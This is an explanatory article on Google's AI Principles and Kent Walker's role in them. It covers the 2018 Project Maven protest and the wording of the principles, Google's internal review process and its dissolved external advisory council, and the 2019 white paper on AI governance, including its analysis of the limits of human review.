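# Kent Walker and Google's AI Principles: the 2018 adoption, the implementation reports and the 2019 white paper

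## What did Google promise in June 2018, and what was Kent Walker's part?

Google's AI Principles are a public statement of how the company would develop and use artificial intelligence. Google published the original version on 7 June 2018, during a dispute with its employees over a military contract. That version lists seven objectives that AI applications should meet and four kinds of application that Google said it would not design or deploy. Google rewrote the principles in February 2025.

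Kent Walker, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor who joined Google in 2006, became the main executive to explain the principles in public. In 2017, he was senior vice president for legal affairs, policy, trust and safety, and the company's philanthropy (Stanford Law School, *Kent Walker*, 2017). His title was Senior Vice President of Global Affairs by August 2018, when Human Rights Watch (2018) copied him on a letter about a censored search app for China. He is now President of Global Affairs and Chief Legal Officer (TechNet, *Kent Walker*).

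### Project Maven and the protest

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with machine learning. It began in April 2017, when the military had millions of hours of footage and too few analysts to watch it. The software used computer vision to find and label objects in the footage, starting with 38 classes that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. The US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* reports a talk in which Maven's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, said he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said AI would not choose targets any time soon, but people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

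Google won its 18-month share of the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The public learned of it in March 2018 from Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published by the news site Gizmodo. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was supplying open-source programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for a human to review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

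Employees wrote an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, demanding that Google cancel the project at once and "publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018) reproduces both demands. More than 3,000 people had signed by mid-April. By the start of June, more than 4,000 had signed and at least a dozen staff had resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

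The size of the contract was also disputed. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that it was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) then quoted internal emails from September 2017 that gave larger figures. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, put the whole deal at $25 to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She added, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took the $250 million for revenue that Google expected to earn, but Black's wording is unclear, and "spend" reads more naturally as the budget for the whole programme, of which Google would have had some share. Greene's $9 million and Black's $15 million are a firmer comparison. The work also mattered to Google's sales staff for more than its price, as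 Black tied Maven to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, where a contract worth $10 billion over ten years, known as JEDI, was coming up.

In April Greene told employees that Google was drafting ethical principles. Fortune, citing the trade site Defense One, reported that she was sorry the company had signed the Maven contract without such principles and promised no similar work until they existed. On 1 June she told Cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 with no follow-on. According to Gizmodo's sources, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. The Intercept (2018) noted the same day that Google had not promised to forgo other military AI contracts. Google published the principles on 7 June.

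### The text and its qualifiers

In Google's announcement, *AI at Google: our principles*, Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. Under the seven objectives, AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the rest. Most of this is good practice in general terms. The seventh objective has more detail, because it lists what Google would consider when judging a likely use:

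- the technology's primary purpose, including how easily someone could adapt it to do harm
- whether it is unique or generally available
- the scale of its effect
- whether Google is supplying a general tool or building a custom one

The exclusions look firmer. Google said it would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies that cause "overall harm" or are likely to. Where there is a "material risk of harm", Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and would add safety constraints.
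2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury.
3. Surveillance technologies, whether they collect information or make use of it, that breach "internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law.

The obvious test of these promises is software that labels vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone video, because that is what the employees were protesting.

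The first exclusion requires Google to weigh benefits against harms, so the result depends on how the software's purpose is described. Greene had told Bloomberg that the job was scanning footage for things like landmines, "saving lives kind of things", in an interview that Mark Bergen reported in May 2018. The Intercept described the aim as better targeting of bombing strikes. On Greene's description, the software passes easily. On The Intercept's, a reviewer must judge whether better images mean fewer dead civilians or simply more strikes. The exclusion has no rule for deciding that and leaves the judgment to Google alone. It also adds very little to the first objective, under which Google would already proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks.

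Labelling software probably escapes the weapons exclusion too. A program that draws a box round a truck is not a weapon. Google said its principal purpose was to help analysts detect objects, and the word "directly" means the exclusion does not cover help that reaches a strike only through an analyst and a commander. But "implementation" refers to what a customer does with a product, and Cukor had spoken of weapon systems detecting objects. A strict reader could use this to argue that the exclusion applies, but would still have to show that the software's help was direct. The grammar leaves unclear whether "principal" also modifies "implementation"; if it does, the reader would have to show that this was the software's principal use as well.

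Google described this promise more broadly elsewhere. In late May it told the *New York Times* that the coming principles precluded the use of AI in weaponry. On 7 June Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company would not support AI "for weaponized systems". A drone that carries missiles is a weaponised system in the ordinary sense, so Greene's wording might have covered Maven, while the formal wording does not.

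It is hard to deny that the software serves surveillance, since Conger and Cameron reported that Maven let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went. Whether the surveillance exclusion applies therefore depends on the meaning of "internationally accepted norms", and Google named no treaty or court as the source of those norms. States have long flown reconnaissance over battlefields. Drone operations outside formal war zones are far more contested, and *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), an Arms Control Association article, gives Yemen as an example. The same labels could be used in either place. The fourth exclusion depends only on purpose. Labelling objects is not an unlawful purpose, and a later unlawful strike would not make it one.

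The considerations under the seventh objective would give a reviewer stronger grounds to object. In April 2018 the digital-rights group EFF argued that Google seemed to have supplied expertise and engineering staff as well as open-source software. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, a Google team visited an air base to meet the analysts who would use the product, and engineers worked with the military on its interface. That is close to a custom solution, which a customer could easily adapt to targeting. But the considerations are only factors to weigh, and none of them rules a project out.

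Greene's post supports this reading. She wrote that Google would fulfil its remaining obligations on the contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles", which makes sense only if some work on Maven could be consistent with them. Google's part in the project ended because of the business decision of 1 June, before the company had published any principles to apply.

Google said explicitly which military work it would continue. Pichai's announcement lists cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The list opens with "these include", so it does not rule out other work, and Google added that it would "actively look for more ways" to help. Greene mentioned productivity tools and other cloud services. Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* noted that this left the cloud business free to pursue lucrative government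 deals. The employees had asked Google to renounce warfare technology, which is a much broader category than weapons.

### Who wrote the principles?

Pichai signed the announcement. Greene wrote the companion post for Google Cloud, which said the company had worked closely with its leading AI researchers on the principles. Google's staff profile *Jen Gennai* credits a less senior author. It says Gennai, who founded the Responsible Innovation team that ran the day-to-day reviews from 2018, "co-authored the AI Principles with a multi-disciplinary group of experts in 2017". Press reports from the time credited more senior people. Bergen wrote in May that Pichai "and his lieutenants" were drafting the text. In June, 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* added the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and "other top brass".

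Walker may well have been among the lieutenants, but none of these reports names him, and there is little contemporary evidence that he drafted, approved or presented the text. The direct claim that he was involved comes from later biographies. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Kent Walker*, he chaired Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives for hard cases, "after overseeing the creation of Google's AI Principles in 2018". The same sentence appears in TechNet's biography, in re:publica's *Kent Walker*, from a 2022 conference, and, with a different name for the council, in GASA's *Kent Walker* in 2026. The wording is nearly identical in all four and very probably came from Google, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

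The claim is still plausible. Walker already oversaw legal affairs, compliance and content policy in 2017, and a statement meant to bind the whole company's business decisions would normally pass through that office. By December 2018 the Responsible Innovation team sat in his department, Global Affairs, according to *Shannon Vallor*, Google's profile of an ethicist who joined the team. But "overseeing" could mean editing drafts or approving other people's, and nothing from 2018 shows which.

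Walker's public role began in December 2018, with the six-month update on training and review that 9to5Google covered. Early in 2019 he emailed staff about the end of the Maven contract. That March, Walker (2019) called the principles "an ethical charter" in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*.

### A charter already under way, or an answer to protest?

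The same phrase appears in Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), which dates the start of work on "an ethical charter" to 2017, after research on algorithmic fairness that went back to 2014. Gennai's profile also gives 2017. Statements from 2018 offer some support for this date. Google told Gizmodo in March, before the open letter appeared in the press, that it was continuing to develop "policies and safeguards" for machine learning. Greene wrote in June that the company had seen the need for principles when it first considered the Maven contract.

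Reporters gave the opposite account. Bergen wrote that the internal backlash had "prompted Pichai to act", and 9to5Google reported that the leadership had been working on the text since the backlash began. Protest is still the usual explanation for Google's retreat from Maven. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes how management first resisted, then reversed course as the revolt grew.

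Greene's apology in April is the most useful evidence here. If she regretted that Google had signed in September 2017 without guidelines, then whatever existed in 2017 was not in force and did not delay the deal. The leaked emails are consistent with this. Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's head scientist, worried about what the press would do with a story about Google and AI weapons, and nobody mentions a charter in the passages The Intercept quoted.

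The two accounts are partly compatible. The objectives on bias, safety and privacy continue work Google was already doing, while the weapons exclusion and the paragraph on military customers read like a reply to the employees' second demand. Most likely, Google was working slowly on a general charter, and the protest pushed it to finish and to add a clause on weapons. This is an inference, and testing it would require a draft from 2017.

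### First reactions

Critics most often complained that the principles were vague. On the day Google published them, Kelleher (2018) wrote in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", and that Google had not specified the norms it would respect. The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) found "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants" and objected that Google had started the military work before it wrote the policy. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19, in *Google*, saw progress but complained that the principles did not define AI and often used generic terms where legal ones were available.

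McGregor and Ng (2018) made the most fundamental objection, in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*. They argued that a company that proceeds whenever benefits exceed risks can justify harming the rights of a few people for the good of many, which human rights exist to prevent. They added that the UN's guiding principles for business cover the effects of a company's conduct as well as its purposes, while Google's text had no impact assessments, no independent oversight and no way for an injured person to bring a claim. Their first point is somewhat overstated, since human-rights law allows proportionate limits on some rights, such as privacy. But a court can review those limits, whereas the 2018 text let Google weigh benefits against risks without outside review.

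The arms-control group Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the pledge and urged Google to back a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Castelino, who reported the group's response, still doubted whether the principles would keep Google out of another project like Maven.

Google did respond to one criticism, CNBC's observation that the promise to "work to limit" harmful applications was less explicit than the company's earlier guidelines. According to Kelleher, Google said it could not control every use of its technology. Greene's post contains the same admission. This is a fair point about open-source code that anyone can download, but it has little bearing on a contract like Maven, where Google knew the customer and had met the analysts who would use the software.

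## How did Google review projects against the principles, and did the reviews work?

In December 2018, Google first explained how it applied the principles, in a post titled *Google AI Principles updates, six months in*. Walker (2018) signed the Spanish version, and VentureBeat attributed the English one to him. By then the company had set up three groups to review new projects, products and deals.

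The Responsible Innovation team ran daily operations and made the first assessment. Google staffed it with user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers, and policy and privacy advisers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its uses. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including decisions that would affect several products. The council was very probably the Advanced Technology Review Council, which Walker chaired, according to his later biographies.

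For each product or deal, reviewers considered the best and worst outcomes and judged their scale, severity and likelihood. Google gave no formula for combining the three, so reviewers had to decide how to weigh a minor harm to millions of people, such as annoyance, against a severe harm to one person, such as a government finding a dissident. The principles were little help, since Google had kept them "intentionally high-level" so they could fit new circumstances.

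Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress Update* (2020) describes the review process in more detail. Any employee could ask for a review, and the central team also searched the pipeline of research and customer deals for risky projects. Reviewers identified the relevant principles, looked for similar past cases and consulted specialists, and the project team then adjusted its plans. If a case reached the executive council, the council could order significant changes or stop the project. The decision could become a precedent, a practice Google compared to case law in a summary of the process. Unlike courts, though, Google has published only a few of its decisions, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats similar cases alike.

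### The first hundred reviews

Google had completed more than 100 reviews by December 2018, and most of the projects passed. Google's example was the addition of guidelines on inclusive machine learning to Cloud AutoML, a service that helps customers train their own models. This was an easy case because the guidelines were meant to prevent bias.

Google changed some other projects. Researchers working on visual speech recognition, which works out words from lip movements, had to explain how it could help people and which limits of the model made misuse harder. Google held back a product in "a small number" of cases. It named one, a general-purpose facial recognition API that would have let customers build face recognition into their own software.

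Ethics training had barely started. Just over 100 of Alphabet's nearly 100,000 employees had tried a course based on materials from Santa Clara University. The post's larger figure, 21,000 employees, counts everyone who had used Google's general machine-learning course, to which the company had added a unit on fairness.

The best-known result of the reviews was Google's decision not to sell general facial recognition software. In another post that month, on AI in Asia, Walker wrote that the technology could help to find missing people but needed careful thought to avoid abuse, as Biometric Update reported. The decision was provisional. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud says it won't sell general facial recognition software*, Google would wait until the technology had improved and the law had dealt with privacy concerns. In its 2021 progress report, Google presented the decision as firmer,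 listing it among its "tough decisions" and writing that it had held to it "despite potential business opportunities". Google had never made the product generally available, so it gave up only potential sales.

Google did allow narrower uses, starting with Celebrity Recognition, which lets media companies search their archives for famous faces. Google hired BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, to assess the tool before launch, and BSR warned that customers could use it for surveillance. Google then restricted it to vetted customers, defined "celebrity" narrowly, let celebrities opt out and stopped customers from adding faces, which prevents them from using the tool to look for private people. This is the most convincing case in Google's own reports because an outside body identified a specific danger and the restrictions address it directly.

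### The text-to-speech paper

Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, published in 2019, gives the fullest account of a single review. The review concerned a Google research group's paper on adaptive text-to-speech. Engineers often had to retrain speech systems from scratch, sometimes with huge amounts of data, for even a slightly different task. The researchers instead trained a network once on a large body of speech and then adapted it to a new speaker with much less data and time. The method could help people who had lost their voices to surgery or the nerve disease ALS, but it could also help a fraudster imitate a particular person or get past a voice lock.

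Reviewers asked whether publishing the paper might cause "overall harm", the phrase in the first exclusion. They also asked whether it might create unfair bias, for example because the model copied the voices of some ages, accents or genders more easily than others. They found little potential for misuse, for two main reasons:

- The method needed good recordings, both for the general training and of the individual speaker. Arbitrary clips from the internet would not do.
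- Listeners could still tell the network's output from the real speaker.

Google therefore let the group publish but decided not to release the models, or the code for building such models from arbitrary data, because of the risk of overall harm.

This was a sensible compromise, because almost anyone can use working code, but rebuilding a system from a paper takes skill and money. But both reasons for publishing depended on the limits of the technology in 2019, and a published method helps other researchers overcome those limits. Cloning a voice from a short, ordinary recording has since become routine. Google's account doesn't include an estimate of how long the limits would last, or what the reviewers concluded about bias, a question they had raised.

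The case led to a company-wide policy. After several more speech projects went to the executive council, it decided that Google would use the technology in its products only with the user's consent and with privacy and security measures on the device, and would not open-source the models.

The other two cases in the 2019 report are less detailed. Cloud AI Hub was a repository where outside organisations could share trained models. Google could not check all the content against the principles, so it launched the service with terms of use, community ratings and a commitment to remove harmful material. Google Translate had tended to make doctors male and nurses female when the original did not specify gender. It now offers both versions of a Turkish sentence such as "o bir doktor". This change fixed an existing product, and the report does not describe a decision about whether to go ahead.

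### What the later reports disclosed

Google also published blog posts about the principles in June 2019 and July 2020. Walker probably signed both with Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI. The posts use "we" for the company throughout, so they are poor evidence of what either man decided.

Google's June 2019 post, *Responsible AI*, mostly summarizes that year's progress report. It includes the speech paper but omits the review's main restriction, the decision to withhold the code and models. In the July 2020 post, Google added the company-wide speech policy and the BSR assessment, and listed questions that kept coming up in reviews, such as when to develop synthetic media and whether to deploy software that reads emotions.

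Google's figures for training became larger and more exact over these years, while its figures for reviews became vaguer:

| Source | Reviews | Cases described | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2018 | More than 100 in six months | Cloud AutoML, visual speech recognition, facial recognition API | More than 100 had tried the ethics course |
| Google, 2019 | "Hundreds" in a year | Text-to-speech, Cloud AI Hub, Translate | About 200 had taken the ethics course in person |
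| Google, 2020 | "Hundreds" since the last report | Face Match, Celebrity Recognition, deepfake detection | More than 10,000 had taken a course on the principles |

Google did not say in any of these accounts how many projects it had refused. That number alone would be hard to interpret, since a low one could mean that reviewers approved nearly everything or that staff dropped bad ideas before review. But the number and a short reason for each refusal would at least have let outsiders begin to judge whether the reviews worked.

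Besides Celebrity Recognition, the table lists two cases from 2020, which were also approved with conditions. Face Match lets a Nest home display recognise members of a household. Google turned it off by default, tested it for bias by gender and skin tone, and kept the matching on the device. The deepfake case resembled the speech paper. Researchers had found ways to fool software that detects faked video, and Google let them publish the findings but not the model. None of the cases in the table involves a military customer, so the table doesn't show how reviewers interpreted the weapons exclusion.

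Google admitted in its 2021 report that it had changed its review of research "to increase consistency and transparency" after "a prominent researcher" left. The researcher was almost certainly Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's ethical AI team, who left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Approving research papers is different from reviewing projects against the principles, but the dispute damaged Google's claim that its own experts could criticise its products freely.

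Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) argues that reviews make commercial sense because catching a problem early saves engineers from rebuilding a product after launch. By February 2026 the emphasis was on launches. Google (2026) wrote that before releasing a model or product it assesses whether its safeguards are adequate "or if additional protections are needed". Both results lead towards a launch, whereas in 2020 Google had also mentioned the option of stopping the project.

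### The external advisory council

In the December 2018 post, Walker promised a group of outside experts to complement the internal reviews. He announced it on 26 March 2019 as the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members were to consider hard questions that arose under the principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Nick Statt, of the news site The Verge, thought Google wanted people to see the council as "a kind of independent watchdog".

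Most objections were to one council member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter against her appointment, citing her positions on transgender rights and immigration. They wrote that by choosing her Google "elevates and endorses her views". Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew from the council. Removing James, however, would have angered conservatives who already distrusted Google. The company dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before the members had met.

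At the time, Google said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment". It was more candid in its 2019 progress report, where it admitted that it had not consulted enough on what expertise it needed, what the council's role was, or "how we would take their perspectives into account". The last failure is the most serious, because if nobody had settled how the council's advice would feed into decisions, the council could not have restrained Google even with members whom everyone respected.

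Google continued to consult outsiders, but it set the terms. It commissioned BSR's assessment and, in 2020, set up the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, a group of academics and community leaders that meets quarterly, but neither arrangement gave outsiders a veto.

### Projects that Google turned down

A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), provides the best evidence that reviewers could cost Google money. In September 2020 a financial company asked Google Cloud to help it use AI to judge who was creditworthy. Google Cloud expected such work to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a place in it. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who worked on responsible AI at Google Cloud, told Reuters that a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers discussed the proposal and voted unanimously against it in October.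 The committee feared that the system would repeat existing racial and gender biases. Reuters also found that Google had blocked new features for analysing emotions since early 2020 because they might be culturally insensitive.

Fortune (2022) reported that Google also turned down a customer who wanted software to estimate how stressed callers to a support line were from their breathing and tone of voice. Andrew Moore, then the head of AI at Google Cloud, said the risk of racial or ethnic bias was too great. A committee called Lemonaid screened custom projects of this kind. It matches one of two Cloud bodies in Google's 2020 progress report, which said that members of the central review team also took part.

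These cases show that the process was more than a formality. The credit decision is especially strong evidence, because the client was ready, the market was large and the harm was only probable. But the evidence is not fully independent, because Reuters relied on interviews with the companies' own ethics chiefs and Moore was describing his own division. Executives naturally choose to describe refusals that reflect well on them, and neither article shows how often a committee approved something it should have stopped. All three decisions were also about bias or cultural sensitivity, which come under the objectives. They are weaker evidence of how Google applied the exclusions, which it had presented as its firmest promises.

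### Can a review office be independent inside Global Affairs?

The Responsible Innovation team was in Walker's department by December 2018. In 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, which enforces rules against abuse of its products. The Responsible Innovation team was not part of the research division, so it was probably one of the teams that moved to Trust and Safety.

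In August 2026 Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported a move in the other direction, citing an internal email. A responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for Global Affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. According to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder for them to see what the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer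 together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

There is a good argument for putting the reviewers in Google's legal department. A reviewer who reports to a product chief depends on someone who wants to launch. Lawyers have less at stake in any one launch and are used to telling colleagues no. The head of the legal department is also senior enough to be obeyed. If Walker did chair the executive council, reviewers in his department could quickly take a project to the people who could stop it.

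But Global Affairs also defends Google in court and lobbies governments over AI rules, and a written finding that a model is dangerous could help a plaintiff or a regulator. Reviewers there may feel pressure to soften such findings or keep them confidential, even if nobody tells them to. Walker's several roles make this worse. He ran the department where the first reviewers worked, probably chaired the council that heard the hardest cases, and wrote the public account of how well the system worked. After the external advisory council ended, no one outside his authority had a formal role in checking that account.

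The answer also depends on the kind of work. Reviewers of a customer contract mainly need the contract, a description of the product and the power to refuse, and Global Affairs can provide all three. Testers of a new model need early access to it and regular contact with its developers. Google gave that as its reason for moving teams into DeepMind in 2024, and its staff made much the same argument against moving out in 2026. Global Affairs can make reviewers independent of a product team but not of Google. That would require a right to publish their findings or to take them to someone outside the company's management, and Google has announced neither.

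## What did the January 2019 white paper ask governments to do?

On 22 January 2019 Google published a white paper on AI policy, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*. Unlike the AI Principles, which apply only to Google, the white paper covers rules for everyone who develops or uses AI. Google asked governments for guidance in five areas: explanations of AI decisions, fairness assessments, safety, the role of people in automated decisions, and legal liability.

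### Who wrote it?

The paper has no named authors, but Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI* identifies Charina Chou as a co-author. Brookings (2018) introduced her as Google's global policy lead for emerging technologies. Becker's Hospital Review attributed the launch post, *Engaging policy stakeholders on issues in AI governance*, to two unnamed Google policy leads. Chou was probably one of them.

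There is no direct evidence that Walker wrote or edited the paper. The closest link is a post on technology policy that Google (2019) published at the start of the year, in which Walker promised "more to say about issues in AI governance" within weeks, almost the paper's title. He also made the paper's main argument in general terms: existing laws already reflect sensible trade-offs, and new rules should start from a specific problem. The text is Google's, though Walker very likely approved it as head of the company's policy department.

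### The case for existing law

Google mainly argued that self-regulation, where an industry sets its own rules, and co-regulation, where it sets them jointly with public authorities, would suffice "in the vast majority of instances". Both would operate within existing law. Google pointed out that health regulators already oversee medical AI, that product liability and negligence law cover AI in physical goods, and that human rights law is a starting point for disputes about privacy and equality. It argued that AI was too new for rigid rules, and that industry and academic experts were well placed to spot new risks. It said self-regulation and co-regulation had been "largely successful" so far, but gave no evidence.

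Google's own historical examples weigh against its claim about self-regulation. The paper describes how the world responded to five earlier technologies, and only the response to genetic engineering began with a voluntary agreement, which scientists made at Asilomar in the 1970s. Governments limited research on human embryos to the first 14 days, banned PCBs (a class of toxic industrial chemicals), and wrote the treaties on nuclear weapons and outer space. Google fairly said that no earlier technology was directly comparable to AI, but that also means the examples do little to support its claim.

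Google did see one general danger in waiting. Without international norms, it wrote, countries might adopt a controversial use of AI just because others were doing so, and companies would face a patchwork of national rules. It proposed a flexible set of international norms, which could be self-regulatory or co-regulatory.

### Explanations that match the stakes

Google asked governments to collect examples of good explanations, publish guidance on hypothetical cases and set minimum standards for each sector. The standards would be higher where more is at stake. If a restaurant's AI system gives a diner a bad table, the diner can ask for another one or leave, so an explanation hardly matters. A prisoner whom a system rates as a poor risk for parole has no such choice and needs grounds to challenge the result.

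Google's main argument against stricter standards is cost. It wrote that specialists with enough time and expertise can usually get some idea of how a complex system works, but that this is seldom affordable at scale, and that a demanding rule could keep life-saving systems out of use. Google also noted that people often fall short of the same standard. An oncologist may struggle to explain a hunch that a cancer has returned, while an AI system could at least show biomarker levels and scans from 100 similar patients.

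The paper's comparison with airlines is less convincing. Google wrote that society does not expect an airline to explain to passengers why a plane takes a particular route. Passengers can accept this because aviation authorities license the airline and investigate its accidents, so someone outside the company can demand the full explanation. Where explanations were not feasible, Google suggested adversarial testing, audits and appeals, but it expected outside bodies to carry out audits only "in some select instances".

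### Which kind of fairness?

Google asked governments to say how they would choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. One of its examples is lending to two groups with different repayment rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 in group A and 60 in group B would repay. A bank that approves 70 from each group treats the groups equally, but however good its software, it must turn away at least 10 people in A who would have repaid and lend to at least 10 in B who will not. If it approves 80 and 60, it can avoid both errors, but group B gets fewer loans, perhaps because past discrimination made its members poorer.

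Google thought it was too early for governments to set numerical rules. It wanted them to explain the trade-offs they make themselves, for example in welfare and criminal justice, so that companies could learn from them. It also warned that some privacy and discrimination laws make bias harder to find, because checking whether a system treats races differently may require inferring people's race. Google had the best reason to ask for help with fairness, because choosing between definitions of it is a political decision that a company has no special authority to make.

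### Safety certification by self-assessment

For safety, Google proposed standard documentation to show that a developer had made proper checks, similar to airlines' maintenance records. It also proposed certification marks for critical uses. To carry the mark, for example, a smart lock that recognises faces or fingerprints might have to exceed a set accuracy on a representative sample of people.

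Google modelled its proposal on Europe's CE mark, which manufacturers of many products apply after assessing the products themselves. It wanted AI developers to assess their own systems too, except in sectors such as medical devices. Existing regulators could ask for the documents and check independently later if concerns arose. This would be cheap and quick, but a regulator would usually step in only after someone had noticed a problem. That risk is more reasonable for a faulty lock than for a system whose first failure could be severe. Google partly recognised this, writing that if a danger is serious and no reliable protection exists, the right decision may be not to release the system.

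The white paper also asked regulators to consider what would be lost by not using AI. People make mistakes too, so an imperfect system may still be safer than the process it replaces.

### When does a human reviewer help?

Google asked governments to determine which decisions AI should never make alone, and to assess different forms of human supervision. It suggested that a final decision on criminal guilt or punishment "should never be delegated to an AI system", even one that would reduce bias, and that people should take part in certain life-altering medical decisions. It also said consumers should always be able to avoid an AI system, though they might have to give up the service. It advised more caution about businesses switching off AI systems, because turning off one that monitors for accidents, for example, could endanger others.

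In the white paper, Google argued against relying on human review of AI systems. It called the assumption that a human overseer will catch a system's mistakes "a fallacy" in many instances, because checking every output is seldom practical. Reviewers therefore see only the outputs with low confidence scores and miss mistakes in those with high scores.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims. It rates its confidence as high for 9,000 of them and gets 2% of those wrong. It rates its confidence as low for the other 1,000 and gets 30% wrong. Staff check only the low-confidence claims and correct four out of five of the errors there.

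| | Confident | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors before review | 180 | 300 | 480 |
| Claims that staff check | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors after review | 180 | 60 | 240 |

Review is well worth doing because it halves the number of errors, but three quarters of the remaining errors are in claims that nobody checked. Even perfect reviewers would leave 180 errors, and checking every claim would take ten times as much work.

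Google added that reviewers get worse with time. When a system is rarely wrong, people stop questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias. They may also lose time or reputation by raising a false alarm. If staff in the example caught only half the errors they saw, 330 would remain. Google suggested hiding the system's answer until the reviewer has decided, setting a quota of queries, or paying rewards for errors found.

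These remedies make reviewers more alert, but they do nothing about the 180 errors in claims that no one checks. Staff could find some of those errors by checking a random sample of the claims the system was confident about. A sample of 500 would contain about 10 errors, enough to reveal a problem. Claimants could also appeal, since people who have wrongly lost a benefit will often know it, even when the system was confident. Google recommended appeals elsewhere in the paper, but warned that manual review would not always be feasible. Google is right that a reviewer is not a guarantee, and that is also a good reason to add other kinds of human review.

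The argument also applies to Google's own systems. According to the paper, YouTube removed 7.8 million videos between July and September 2018, and its software had flagged 81% of them first. Those figures do not count harmful videos that neither the software nor users flagged. By the same reasoning, Google's assurance about human review in Project Maven was weak, because a person who sees only flagged images cannot notice what the software missed.

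### Caution on liability

Google wrote that a person or organisation must always answer for what an AI system does. It opposed making AI systems legal persons, partly because wrongdoers could then shift blame to their machines. It also asked governments to leave general liability law alone unless thorough research showed that it had failed.

The European Commission was then considering whether to treat stand-alone software as a product. That would bring AI systems under strict liability, where an injured person does not have to prove the defendant was at fault. Google objected that companies could then be liable for problems they didn't know about and couldn't influence, and that this would discourage innovation and competition. It also opposed joint liability, which lets a claimant recover the full damages from any one of several defendants. Google argued that claimants would pursue the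 biggest companies, so smaller ones would have less reason to behave responsibly.

Both objections have some merit, but Google would often be the biggest defendant. Google also conceded the best argument for strict liability, which is that so many people and companies contribute to a complex AI system that a victim may be unable to show who was at fault. Strict liability puts the cost on producers, who can spread it through prices or insurance. Under joint liability, a defendant who pays the full sum can in many legal systems recover part of it from the others, so small companies may still have to pay a share.

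Google preferred narrower measures. If Europe wanted strict liability for AI that determines medical treatment, it could update its medical device rules and leave other software alone. Governments could also consider safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions, or caps on damages like those for nuclear power plants. Compulsory insurance might work better where court cases would be expensive and have little deterrent effect.

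Google wanted companies to have a defence under any liability system if they could show they had not caused a reasonably foreseeable harm. This would restore much of the fault test that strict liability removes, although the company would have to provide the evidence. The EU did not follow this advice, and in 2024 it adopted a new product liability directive that covers software.

### The uses that Google postponed

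At the end of the paper, Google wrote that some contentious uses could change society so much that companies alone should not set the standards. It said this was "because to delegate such decisions to companies would be undemocratic", not because companies are untrustworthy. Such uses greatly and irrevocably increase the possible scale of harm, and reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line. Google's examples included a new kind of weapon, and technology that stops people from being anonymous in a crowd or trusting what they see. Google did not give its views on these uses but promised to share them "in the near future".

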